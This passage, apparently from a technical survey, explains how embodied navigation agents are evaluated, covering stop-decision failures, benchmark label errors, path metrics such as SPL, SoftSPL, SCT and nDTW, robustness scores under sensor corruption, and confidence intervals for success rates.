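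On R2R-CE, Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 9 points for Haiku 5.5 (58.3% against 49.0%) and only 2 points for the stronger Opus 5.5 (84.7% against 82.3%). In one run they examined, Opus 5.5 failed 18 of 100 episodes. It had come within 3 m of the goal in five of them. It stopped less than 4 m away in seven, once at 3.03 m, so a 4 m limit would have raised its success rate from 82% to 89%.

Oracle success can overstate an agent's ability, because an agent that wanders through every room will pass most objects even if it recognises none of them. It can also understate that ability, because an agent that stops too early never gets the chance to reach the goal. For example, AlphaNav, the agent described in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output*, stopped before making any decision within 3 m of the goal in 34% of episodes.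 Stops more than 5 m from the goal accounted for 69% of its failures. Requiring more confidence before a stop hardly helped. The success rate stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% at every setting from 0.6 to 0.9.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *STOPWATCH*, trained two versions of an ObjectNav agent, and both show the same problem. One received only camera images and its own past actions. The other also received text giving the correct names of the objects in view and the distance to the goal. The table shows their results on the 3,000 HM3D-OVON episodes with unseen categories. Here "reached" means the agent came within 0.25 m of an accepted viewpoint.

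| Outcome | Camera only | With correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal and succeeded | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached it, then stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached it, then ran out of steps | 536 | 139 |
| Never reached it, stopped elsewhere | 507 | 0 |
| Never reached it, ran out of steps | 205 | 182 |

The camera-only agent reached the goal in 76% of episodes (its oracle success) but succeeded in 52%. With the correct text, success rose to 89% and oracle success to 94%. Much of the gain in oracle success probably came from the 507 episodes in which the camera-only agent had stopped at the wrong place before reaching the goal. Its oracle success of 76% therefore underestimated what it could do with perfect stopping, although the text may also have helped it search.

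Fixing the stop decision doesn't always turn a failure into a success, though. VLFM failed in 36.4% of episodes on HM3D v2, and Wu and colleagues traced 33.2 of those percentage points to stopping at the wrong object or rejecting the right one. Their add-on program, CLOSER, cut these failures to 15.7 points, but VLFM's success rate rose only from 63.6% to 66.1%. Many of the episodes that no longer failed this way failed in another, for instance by running out of time or colliding. So a count of stopping failures is closer to an upper limit on the gain from fixing them than to a forecast of that gain.

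### The STOPWATCH audit

Liu and colleagues also found that HM3D-OVON's official rule rejects many correct stops. The people who labelled the buildings chose their own names for objects, and the benchmark accepts a stop only if the label matches the goal word. An agent looking for a couch can therefore fail by stopping at one labelled "sofa". To fix this, Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes and accepted any object in the goal's class.

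Other labels were missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues compared rendered images with the labels by hand and flagged each combination of building and category with repeated errors. They dropped the affected episodes, along with those in which the robot could not reach any accepted stopping place. In a new set they built from Matterport3D buildings, they also dropped episodes whose goal names were too broad to specify a type of object. In total, they removed 23% of the episodes with unseen categories, leaving 2,309 of 3,000. The other sets lost between 9.5% (HM3D with six categories) and 60% (the new set).

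The corrected rule requires the agent to stop within 0.25 m of a viewpoint from which the object fills more than 5% of the image. It is more lenient about names but can be stricter about how well the agent could see the object.

To find out how high a score could go, Liu and colleagues ran the program that had produced their training examples. This "expert" explores a building systematically and recognises objects from the simulator's labels. On the unseen categories, it scored 72% under the official rule and 96% under the corrected one. The difference came from runs where the expert stopped at an object that counts as the goal under the merged classes but not under the official rule.

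The official ceiling is therefore 72%, although an agent could exceed it by guessing the labellers' wording. The extra score would come only from predicting names, which is of no use to someone who wants a robot to find the couch.

The next table compares six systems under both protocols. DAgRL is the baseline that came with HM3D-OVON, and Nav-R² and LightNav-0 are agents built on vision-language models.

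| System | OVON unseen, official | OVON unseen, corrected | HM3D six categories, official | HM3D six categories, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOPWATCH | 53.9 | 69.6 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| LightNav-0 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| VLFM | 39.0 | 52.8 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | 32.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 | 49.0 |
| Nav-R² | 27.4 | 34.0 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| DAgRL | 21.0 | 26.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 |

On OVON, the correction raises every score and leaves the order unchanged. On the six-category set, it lowers Uni-NaVid's score from 62.5% to 49.0%, moving it from fourth place to last, while DAgRL's score only drops from 54.0% to 53.3%. With 905 episodes left, DAgRL's new 4-point lead over Uni-NaVid could be due to chance, but Uni-NaVid's 13.5-point drop is much too large for that. Liu and colleagues attribute some systems' lower scores to the new requirement that the goal be clearly visible. This may explain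 Uni-NaVid's drop, but they don't test it for individual systems.

The comparison changes the rule and the episodes together, so it can't show which caused the reversal. Separating their effects would require scoring the same runs under the official rule on the 905 remaining episodes and under the corrected rule on all 1,000.

Liu and colleagues also benefit from their own correction. Their lead over LightNav-0 grew from 6.4 to 8.8 points on OVON's unseen categories, from 2.4 to 5.9 on the six-category set, and from 0.9 to 7.1 on Matterport3D. Their agent learned from an expert that stopped at any object in the merged classes, so its training matched the corrected rule. This calls for caution about the size of their lead, but less about the results for Uni-NaVid and DAgRL, which other teams built.

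### Wrong heights and disputed stops

Goal positions can be wrong even when the labels are correct. When Chabal and colleagues tested FOM-Nav on HM3D v2, many episodes were counted as failures although the agent had reached the target. Several viewpoints had the wrong height, so an agent standing at the right spot on the floor was still too far away when distance was measured in three dimensions. The researchers therefore used horizontal distance for this dataset only.

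The fix is sensible, but it could count an agent as successful on the wrong floor, directly above or below the goal. That is unlikely for FOM-Nav, which treats stairs as obstacles. The fix's effect on comparisons with other papers is less clear. VLFM's success rate on HM3D v2 was nearly the same in the FOM-Nav team's test (64.0%) as in those of Wu and colleagues (63.6%) and Liu and colleagues (64.7%). Either the other two teams made the same correction or it made little difference to VLFM.

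Wang and colleagues looked for such errors by having people review 1,000 episodes from five buildings. The reviewers judged 880 episodes successful, but the simulator had scored 21 of those as failures. This lowered the success rate only from 88.0% to 85.9%, but the 21 episodes made up 15% of the simulator's 141 failures. A study of why agents fail that relied on the simulator's scores would therefore include episodes that reviewers had judged successful.

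The official ceiling is also much higher on their main dataset, Gibson, than on OVON. Five robotics researchers who steered the simulated robot on a sample of Gibson episodes succeeded in 98% of them.

### Corruptions that damage the stop decision

A blurred camera can stop an agent from reaching an object, or from recognising it on arrival. Both failures lower the success rate, but they have different remedies. The oracle stop that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used in RobustNav helps to distinguish them. It made a significant difference only in ObjectNav, presumably because the PointNav agents could already detect their arrival with a position sensor.

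The oracle stop raised the camera-only ObjectNav agent's success rate by 7.12 points without corruption, 7.76 with motion drift, and 13.88 with both defocus blur and motion drift. The success rates in the table are the published rates plus these gains.

| Condition | SR, agent decides | SR, oracle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.05 | 38.17 |
| Motion drift | 29.68 | 37.44 |
| Defocus blur and motion drift | 4.57 | 18.45 |

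Under blur and drift, the agent keeps 15% of its clean score if it decides when to stop and 48% if the oracle decides. It still gets to the object about half as often as it does in clean conditions, so the 15% figure alone understates how well it can navigate with a blurred camera.

In points, however, the loss shrinks only from 26.5 to 19.7, so the oracle stop removes about a quarter of it. Most of the loss arises before the agent reaches the object, because it steers poorly, searches poorly or stops too early. Some of the oracle's gain could also come from agents that passed the object by luck. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate module that estimates their progress towards the goal, which might help with stopping but would not improve the search.

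Drift alone hardly changes either column. It affects the robot's movements but not its images, so the agent can still recognise the object when it arrives.

Label errors affect retention less than the success rate if they reject a constant share of correct stops. For example, if a rule wrongly rejects a quarter of them, success rates of 80% and 40% become 60% and 30%, but retention is still 50%. The errors on OVON's unseen categories come close to this pattern, with corrected scores between 1.24 and 1.35 times the official ones for the six systems. An official retention figure there may therefore be roughly right even though both scores behind it are too low. On six-category HM3D, the ratio of corrected to official scores ranges from 0.78 for Uni-NaVid to 1.03 for VLFM. If a corruption changes where an agent stops as much as these systems differ from one another, retention on that set could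 depend heavily on the rule.

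## How path quality is scored

An agent that stops in the right place may have walked straight there or wandered through half the building first. Most papers measure the difference with SPL, which Anderson and colleagues proposed as the field's main metric. For N episodes, the formula is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest walkable path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. The table applies the formula to three invented PointNav episodes in which the agent must stop within 0.2 m of the goal.

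| Episode | Shortest path | Agent's path | Distance left at stop | Success | SPL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m | 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Detour | 6 m | 10 m | 0 m | 1 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Near miss | 10 m | 9.7 m | 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is 67% and SPL is 1.6/3, or 0.53. The third episode has an almost perfect route but adds nothing to either score, because the agent stopped 10 cm too early.

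The maximum in the formula keeps scores from exceeding 1. In VLN, an agent may stop up to 3 m before the end of the route, so it could complete a 10 m route by walking 7 m. Without the maximum, it would score 1.43.

### The shortest path as a reference for search

In ObjectNav, ℓ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the nearest instance of the target object. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that starts near one chair but finds a more distant one succeeds with a low SPL. Even an agent that searches perfectly loses credit, because it can't know in advance where the object is.

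Suppose an agent starts at a junction of four identical corridors, each 4 m long, with the object at the end of one of them. If the agent has to walk to the end of a corridor to check it, its path is 4, 12, 20 or 28 m long, depending on luck. The four SPL terms are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, which average 0.42. No strategy can score higher than this on average.

Liu and colleagues therefore left SPL out of their main results. In an appendix, they report a variant of SPL in which ℓ is the path length of their expert program. The table gives results for four systems on the corrected HM3D-OVON episodes with unseen categories.

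| System | SR | SPL, shortest path | SPL, expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOPWATCH | 69.6 | 36.5 | 50.7 |
| LightNav-0 | 60.8 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| VLFM | 52.8 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Uni-NaVid | 41.0 | 16.7 | 23.0 |

Scoring agents against the expert's path instead of the shortest path raises every score but doesn't change the agents' ranking, either here or on the two other datasets in the appendix. The shortest-path reference therefore makes search agents look worse than they are, but it hardly affects comparisons between them. The choice between success rate (SR) and success weighted by path length (SPL) matters more, since VLFM's success rate is 8 points lower than LightNav-0's but it scores higher on both path measures.

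The expert's path is also an imperfect reference because it depends on one particular program, and an agent that searches faster than that program gets no extra credit.

### Partial credit with SoftSPL

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, replaced the success term with progress towards the goal:

SoftSPL = (1 − d_end/d_start) × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

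Here d_start and d_end are the walking distances to the goal at the start and end of the episode. The near miss in the first table now scores 0.97 instead of 0, which raises the average of the three episodes from 0.53 to 0.86.

Datta and colleagues tested PointNav agents on 994 Gibson episodes, with exact motion and with noise modelled on a real robot. The classical agent uses SLAM, and the odometry agent uses visual odometry from depth images. For the last row, they retrained the odometry agent's odometry and navigation with noisy motion.

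| Agent and motion | SR | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal position sensor, exact | 94.8 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| No position information, exact | 9.9 | 9.6 | 72.6 |
| Classical, exact | 70.8 | 47.8 | 58.4 |
| Classical, noisy | 70.0 | 26.7 | 30.1 |
| Odometry, exact | 53.5 | 50.8 | 81.3 |
| Odometry, noisy, retrained | 6.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

The agent without position information has a very low SPL, but its SoftSPL shows that it usually gets most of the way to the goal and then stops in the wrong place. Partial credit can also overrate an agent. With noisy motion, the odometry agent has almost twice the SoftSPL of the classical agent, although it reaches the goal in 6% of episodes and the classical agent does so in 70%. The classical agent takes long detours, but it is the better choice when the robot has to reach the goal.

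SoftSPL also has more than one definition. In the original, progress is negative if the agent ends up farther from the goal than it started, and *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses the same formula. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning* (2021) replaces negative progress with zero. An agent that starts 4 m from the goal, walks 2 m directly away from it and stops scores −0.5 under the first definition and 0 under the second. A corruption that sends agents the wrong way therefore lowers the score less under the second.

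### Completion time instead of distance

SPL takes no account of time. A robot that turns on the spot at 10 degrees a second needs 9 seconds for a right angle, long enough to drive 2.25 m at 0.25 m/s, but the turn adds nothing to its path length. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed a metric that counts this time:

SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

C is the time the agent took, and T is the shortest time in which a robot with given speed limits could reach the goal. The researchers estimated T with a path planner that accounts for the robot's ability to turn while driving.

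One study compared agents that must stop to turn with agents that can curve, all with the same top speeds, using success weighted by path length (SPL) and success weighted by completion time (SCT). On the episodes that every agent completed, the stop-and-turn agents had an SPL of about 95 and an SCT of about 72, while the curving agents had an SPL of about 90 to 92 and an SCT of 88 to 94. In twelve runs on a real LoCoBot, the curving agent took an average of 48 seconds, compared with 74 for the stop-and-turn agent, which had a higher SPL and a slightly shorter path (6.81 m against 6.95 m).

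SCT would also detect a corruption that makes an agent hesitate or look around more without leaving its route, but it requires an estimate of T for each episode and robot. Counting actions is simpler. *ADAPT* (2026) reports "success weighted by number of actions" alongside SPL.

### Fidelity to a described route

In VLN, the instructed path may not be the shortest. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) gives an example with a winding instructed route. An agent that ignores the route and goes straight to the goal gets an SPL of 1.0, while one that follows it closely gets 0.17.

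Their alternative, coverage weighted by length score (CLS), has two factors. Coverage (PC) is the average of exp(−d/d_th) over the points of the described route, where d is the distance from each point to the nearest part of the agent's path and d_th is the success distance, usually 3 m. The length score compares the agent's path length p with an expected length E, which is the coverage times the length of the described route:

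CLS = PC × E / (E + |E − p|)

In the example, the obedient agent scores 0.87 and the other 0.23.

However, CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits the points. If the instruction describes a loop around a table, an agent that walks the loop backwards gets a perfect score. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, fixed this with a method that aligns two sequences without changing their order. DTW is the smallest total distance between matched points over all such alignments. The score is

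nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th))

where |R| is the number of points on the described route. A variant called SDTW sets the score to zero if the episode fails.

Suppose an agent walks parallel to a straight 10 m route, 1 m to the side. If both paths have a point every 0.25 m, nDTW is exp(−1/3), or 0.72, while CLS is only 0.51 because the offset lowers both of its factors. Only when both paths have the same density of points is nDTW insensitive to that density, as Ilharco and colleagues describe it. If the described route has a point every 2 m and the agent's path has one every 0.25 m, each of the agent's 41 points adds at least 1 m to DTW, but |R| is only 6. nDTW for the same walk then falls to about 0.10 or less, so a paper has to state the spacing.

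Ilharco and colleagues also asked nine people to rank paths by how well they matched a reference path. nDTW's rankings were closer to the people's than CLS's were in 162 comparisons and further away in 46. The paths were random walks on an artificial grid, so the result may not fully apply to paths through buildings.

How much SPL penalizes an agent for following an instruction instead of taking the shortest path depends on the dataset. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Krantz calculated that an agent that followed instructions perfectly would get an SPL of 0.959 in unseen buildings on the continuous version of R2R, only about 4 points below the maximum. Jain and colleagues built a harder dataset, R4R, by joining pairs of R2R routes. Its routes in unseen buildings average 20.2 m, while the direct paths average 10.1 m, so the same agent would get an SPL of roughly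 0.5.

Jain and colleagues also tested two agents on R4R with only the last five words of each instruction. The agent trained to reach the goal had a CLS of 20.4 with or without the missing words, while the agent trained to follow the route fell from 34.6 to 25.3. The goal-trained agent is therefore more robust by retention (100% against 73%), but it was apparently making little use of the missing words. The route-trained agent still followed the route better with five words than the goal-trained agent did with full instructions.

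### Counting collisions

These metrics don't capture contact with an obstacle unless it changes the agent's path, time or success. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting collisions as well as SPL, but papers count collisions differently. Suppose a robot pushes against a wall for ten steps in a row, later brushes a table for one step, and still reaches the goal. *Successful but Unsafe* would count this as eleven collision steps, two collision events and one "dirty success", meaning a success with any contact.

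"Collision rate" is ambiguous too. In *TANGO* (2026), it is the share of episodes with at least one collision, whereas Lin and colleagues use it to mean the frequency of collisions within an episode. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025), a benchmark with moving people, counts an episode as successful only if there are no collisions.

Counting successes without contact separately can reveal improvements that the success rate does not show. With sliding on, the collision guard in *Successful but Unsafe* raised the share of successes without contact by 4 to 12 points but left the success rate unchanged.

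### Motion noise under two metrics

How serious a disturbance looks depends on the metric. One of RobustNav's tests uses a noise model from PyRobot, a robot-control library, that makes the simulated robot drift and slip sideways. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that this noise lowered the PointNav camera agent's success rate by only 3 points but its SPL by 15. The ObjectNav agent's SPL also fell, although its success rate rose slightly. That rise was 16 more successes in 1,095 episodes, which could easily be chance.

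SPL combines two kinds of failure, not arriving and arriving by a long route. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, an agent that succeeds half the time by the shortest route has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. Dividing SPL by the success rate separates the two. The result, which Yin and Ma call "efficiency on successes", is the average of ℓ/max(p, ℓ) over the successful episodes. The table shows this value for agents with only a camera, calculated from Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results.

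| Task and disturbance | SR | SPL | Efficiency on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, clean | 98.82 | 83.13 | 84% |
| PointNav, PyRobot noise | 96.00 | 67.79 | 71% |
| PointNav, spatter | 33.58 | 24.72 | 74% |
| PointNav, motor failure | 20.56 | 17.63 | 86% |
| ObjectNav, clean | 31.05 | 14.26 | 46% |
| ObjectNav, PyRobot noise | 32.51 | 11.26 | 35% |
| ObjectNav, motor failure | 4.20 | 2.43 | 58% |

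PyRobot noise mainly lengthens the PointNav agent's routes, while spatter mainly stops it from arriving.

Some of the extra path length under PyRobot noise may come from the noise itself rather than the agent's decisions. In the settings Datta and colleagues list for this noise, even a turn on the spot shifts the robot by a few centimetres. If the simulator counts these shifts as movement, eight turns at 5 cm each add 0.4 m to a 4 m route and lower its SPL term from 1 to 0.91.

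### The easier episodes survive

In the motor-failure rows, disabling one of the robot's turns seems to make its routes more efficient. This is probably because the agents now succeed mostly in episodes that hardly need the missing turn, where routes tend to be direct, and the average no longer includes the harder episodes.

Spatter also shifts the PointNav agent's successes toward short routes, because it lowers the agent's success rate far more on long routes than on short ones. If RobustNav's three length groups are about equal in size, short routes make up 72% of the successes under spatter, compared with about a third in the clean test.

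Averaging efficiency over only the successful episodes can hide a drop in performance. Suppose half the episodes are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds in all of them, with an efficiency of 90% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. Its average is 75%. If a corruption makes it fail every hard episode and lowers its efficiency on the easy ones to 85%, the average rises to 85%, although the agent did worse on both kinds.

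The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Half a metre of wasted movement lowers the SPL term by 20% on a 2 m route but by only 5% on a 10 m route, so a shift towards short routes can make an agent look less efficient.

A fairer comparison uses only the episodes that succeeded both with and without the corruption. Yokoyama and colleagues did this for their agents and kept 87% of the test episodes. For PyRobot noise in PointNav, at least 94.8% of the episodes succeeded in both conditions, based on the success rates, so differences in which episodes succeeded can explain little of the fall in efficiency from 84% to 71%. For motor failure, at most 226 of the 1,100 PointNav episodes would remain. A paper should also report the number of episodes compared and the success rate on the full set.

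## From episode results to a robustness score

Testing an agent on 1,000 episodes, once clean and once under each of twelve corruptions, produces 13,000 episode results. Papers average these into one score per condition and compare the corrupted scores with the clean one. The method of comparison can change which agent looks robust, and many reported differences are small enough to be due to chance.

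### The corrupted score, the drop and retention

Papers commonly summarise the effect of a corruption as the corrupted score itself, the absolute drop (the clean score minus the corrupted one, in points) or the retention. The table shows all three for two camera-only agents that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested under speckle noise.

| Agent | SR, clean | SR, speckle noise | Absolute drop | Retention |
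|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | 98.82 | 67.42 | 31.4 | 68% |
| ObjectNav | 31.05 | 9.04 | 22.0 | 29% |

The PointNav agent looks less robust than the ObjectNav agent by absolute drop but much more robust by retention. The ObjectNav agent could not have lost 31.4 points, because it started with only 31.05. The drop shows how many extra trips will fail, and retention shows how much of an agent's ability remains. The corrupted score matters most when choosing a robot for bad conditions.

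The summaries can also disagree for systems that do the same task. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot-arm control programs under 22 disturbances. AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95.00% to 49.67%, and UniVLA's from 79.00% to 39.68%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39.3 against 45.3) but also retained a slightly smaller share of its clean score (50.2% against 52.3%). The summaries can disagree like this only when the clean scores differ. GR00T-N1.7 also started at 95.00% but fell to 57.38%, so it beats AVA-VLA on all three summaries.

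Retention can make a weak agent look robust. An agent whose score falls from 4% to 3.6% retains 90%, while one that falls from 80% to 60% retains only 75% but is far more useful. Agents can also reach some goals by chance. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested a trained agent in a simple two-room simulation. The agent reached 42 of 50 goals, and random actions reached 9. If a corruption reduced that agent to acting at random, it would still retain 9/42, or 21%. Reporting a random agent's score on the same episodes would let readers see how much of the retention to discount.

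### An average that hides a collapse

Jiang and colleagues combine retention across corruptions in their Performance Retention Score (PRS). For K corruptions, it is

PRS = (1/K) × Σ mₖ/m₀

where m₀ is the agent's clean score and mₖ its score under corruption k. The score can use either success rate or SPL. The table works it out for the ObjectNav agent L3MVN, whose clean success rate was 50%, under the four depth corruptions.

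| Depth corruption | SR | Ratio to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.04 |
| Missing data | 25 | 0.50 |
| Multipath | 34 | 0.68 |
| Quantization | 51 | 1.02 |
| Average | 28 | 0.56 |

The agent with a PRS of 0.56 performs almost as well as normal under one depth-sensor fault and almost never succeeds under another. An agent that retained exactly 56% of its performance under all four faults would have the same PRS, so the score doesn't show how much performance varies between faults.

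Jiang and colleagues give the range of PRS as 0 to 1, but the ratio for quantization is above 1. The extra point is probably due to chance, but the formula does allow a gain under one corruption to offset a loss under another. They also warn that PRS "saturates for agents near the performance floor", and they report the absolute scores next to it.

The result also depends on which corruptions are averaged. VLFM's leading score of 0.94 covers only the eight camera corruptions. Its ratios under three of the four depth corruptions are 0, 0.54 and 0.98. For the fourth, missing data, Jiang and colleagues report only that VLFM's performance fell less than L3MVN's, which puts its ratio above 0.50. If that ratio is at most 1, VLFM's PRS over all twelve corruptions is between 0.80 and 0.84. WMNav has a PRS of 0.87 on depth, so it would overtake VLFM on the full set if it scored more than about 0.82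 on the camera corruptions.

Even the full set of twelve faults is weighted, since the eight camera faults together count twice as much as the four depth faults. A robot whose depth camera often faces glass needs different weights. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their overall score describes one particular mixture of ten vision disturbances and only two that change the robot's surroundings.

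### Reporting the worst case

A paper can report the lowest retention next to the average. The next table gives both for the four agents of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, first over the seven camera corruptions and then with motor failure added as an eighth corruption.

| Agent and sensors | Mean, camera faults | Worst, camera faults | Mean, motor failure added | Worst, motor failure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
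| PointNav, camera | 71% | 34% | 65% | 21% |
| PointNav, camera and depth | 99% | 90% | 89% | 21% |
| ObjectNav, camera | 27% | 16% | 26% | 14% |
| ObjectNav, camera and depth | 54% | 28% | 50% | 18% |

The PointNav agent with depth has an excellent average and an excellent worst case when the tested faults exclude motor failure. Adding motor failure lowers its average by 10 points and its worst case by 69. The worst case shows a collapse that the average hides, but it depends even more than the average does on which faults the designers thought to include and how severe they made them.

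The lowest of several measured scores also tends to underestimate the true lowest score. Suppose an agent truly retains 80% under each of twelve corruptions, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the twelve results will then be about 72% on average. This bias grows as more corruptions are tested and shrinks as more episodes are run under each one.

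A report should therefore name the worst case and include the full table of results. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, the seven programs had an average retention of 46% under motion blur, but individual results ranged from 2% to 69%. One program, OpenVLA-OFT, retained 0.4% when the instruction contained a distracting extra clause, compared with about 65% under the other language disturbances. A reader who saw only one summary figure each for motion blur and language would miss both the 2% and the 0.4%.

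### How precise one success rate is

If n episodes are independent and the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that succeeds in 57% of the 1,839 R2R-CE episodes, this is √(0.57 × 0.43/1,839), or 1.15 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 54.7% to 59.3%.

With few episodes or extreme rates, the Wilson interval works better. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot controllers, gives its endpoints as

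[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is now the measured rate and z is 1.96. For the 42 successes in 50 episodes, Singh reports a 95% interval of 71.5% to 91.7%. The formula also handles an agent that never succeeds. The simple standard error would be zero, as if the result were certain, but the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 100 episodes reaches up to 3.7%.

Small tests remain common. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) used 50 episodes for each of its four navigation tests. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The episodes were selected to balance buildings and object categories, so their mix differs from that of the full test sets, and the paper reports its averages as results for these subsets only.

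*Uni-LaViRA* (2026) checked its 100-episode subsets by running existing agents on them and comparing the results with published scores on the full sets. Of 34 results, 62% agreed within 2 points and 91% within 5. Random sampling with a standard error of 5 points would put only about 31% within 2 points and 68% within 5. The subsets were stratified, which can reduce the error, and some of the 34 results were not success rates. But even an error of 3 points is too large for comparing two agents that differ by 2 points.

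According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per agent. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Comparing agents on the same episodes

Some episodes are easy for every agent and others are hard for every agent. Running two agents on the same fixed episodes lets an experimenter ignore those where both succeed or both fail and look only at those where one succeeds and the other fails.

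Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their ObjectNav agent, VTM-Nav, with WMNav on the same 1,000 HM3D episodes. VTM-Nav succeeded in 72.0% and WMNav in 70.0%. Both succeeded in 608 episodes, only VTM-Nav in 112, and only WMNav in 92. The difference of 2.0 points has a standard error of 2.0 points if the results are treated as two independent samples, but √(112 + 92 − 20²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.4 points, if they are paired by episode. Pairing gives about the same precision as doubling the number of episodes, but the difference is still not clearly different from zero.

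Checking whether two agents' separate intervals overlap can therefore be misleading. In *LangMap* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for several goals in a row, PlaNaVid scored 42.8% (interval 39.3 to 46.1) and MTU3D scored 38.0% (34.5 to 41.4). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference of 4.8 points is entirely above zero, from 2.2 to 7.3.

Even a paired test can't show a significant difference between two agents if they disagree on too few episodes. When Singh compared two agents on the same 50 episodes, one reached 47 goals and the other 42, and all five disagreements favoured the first agent. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all five falling the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. So five disagreements can never reach the 5% level, while six in the same direction would give 3.1%.

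The same method can compare one agent's results with and without a corruption. The agent might succeed in 70% of episodes in both runs, but in different episodes. A paired table would show that the corruption changed what the agent can do, even though the average stayed the same.

### Episodes from the same building

The formulas above assume independent episodes. Episodes from one building share its rooms, furniture and scanning errors, so an agent that mistakes a glass door for an opening may fail in many of them. More episodes in the same buildings make the score more precise for those buildings but give little information about new ones.

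A standard correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per building and ρ is the correlation between two episodes in the same building. The 1,839 R2R-CE episodes come from 11 buildings, about 167 from each. A correlation of only 0.02 would make the factor 4.3 and raise the standard error from 1.15 to 2.4 points, as if the test had about 430 independent episodes. The true correlation probably differs by agent and corruption. RobustNav has the same problem with its 15 test apartments.

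The usual way to avoid guessing the correlation is to use a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For claims about new buildings, the experimenter draws whole buildings, each with all its episodes. *NavHarness* (2026) does this with 36 buildings and 5,000 repetitions.

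*Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) uses 200 episodes from 53 houses, and its bootstrap resamples episodes rather than houses. The paper states that its intervals may be too narrow for claims about new houses, and that a house-level bootstrap could change the results that are close to zero.

Resampling buildings doesn't always widen an interval. Xu and colleagues drew whole buildings, kept both agents' results together, and got an interval of −0.60 to 3.87 points for their 2-point gain. The simple paired calculation gives about −0.8 to 4.8. Subtracting one agent's result from the other's removes much of the difference between easy and hard buildings. Drawing whole buildings was also necessary because VTM-Nav remembers a building from one episode to the next, which makes its results within a building dependent by design. They call the difference in success rate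 unresolved, but the interval for the gain in SPL is above zero.

### Errors in a ratio

Retention inherits the errors of both the corrupted and the clean score. If the two errors are independent and small, the relative errors combine as

SE(R)/R ≈ √[(SE(mₖ)/mₖ)² + (SE(m₀)/m₀)²]

where R is the retention. For the speckle-noise results, this gives the ObjectNav agent a retention of 29% with a standard error of 3.1 points, and the PointNav agent 68% with a standard error of 1.4 points. The numbers of episodes are almost the same, but the ObjectNav agent's scores are low, so the same error in points is a larger share of them. With only 100 episodes, the ObjectNav agent's standard error would be about 10 points, and its retention could plausibly be anything from 10% to 50%.

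Pairing usually reduces this error too, because a set of easy episodes raises both scores. The formula above ignores this effect, but a bootstrap accounts for it if each episode's clean and corrupted results are drawn together and the ratio is recalculated for each sample. He and colleagues treat their collision rate this way, recomputing total contacts divided by total steps in each of 10,000 samples.

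An average of many ratios can also look more precise than it is. Chen and colleagues ran 13,200 disturbed episodes per program but only 200 clean ones, which serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of disturbance and severity. If the clean score is too high by chance, all 66 ratios are too low, and averaging them does not remove the error. UniVLA's clean score of 79.00% has a standard error of 2.9 points if the 200 episodes are independent. This alone gives its retention of 50.2% a standard error of 1.8 points, almost as large as its 2.1-point gap to AVA-VLA. So the conflict between drop and retention for these two programs illustrates the arithmetic well, but it could disappear with more clean episodes.

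### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. An evaluation seed determines the random parts of a test, such as the motion noise, the position of drops on the lens or the agent's random choices. A training seed controls the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Repeating a test with new evaluation seeds shows how much one trained agent's score varies, but measuring how much the method's results vary requires training the agent again with new training seeds.

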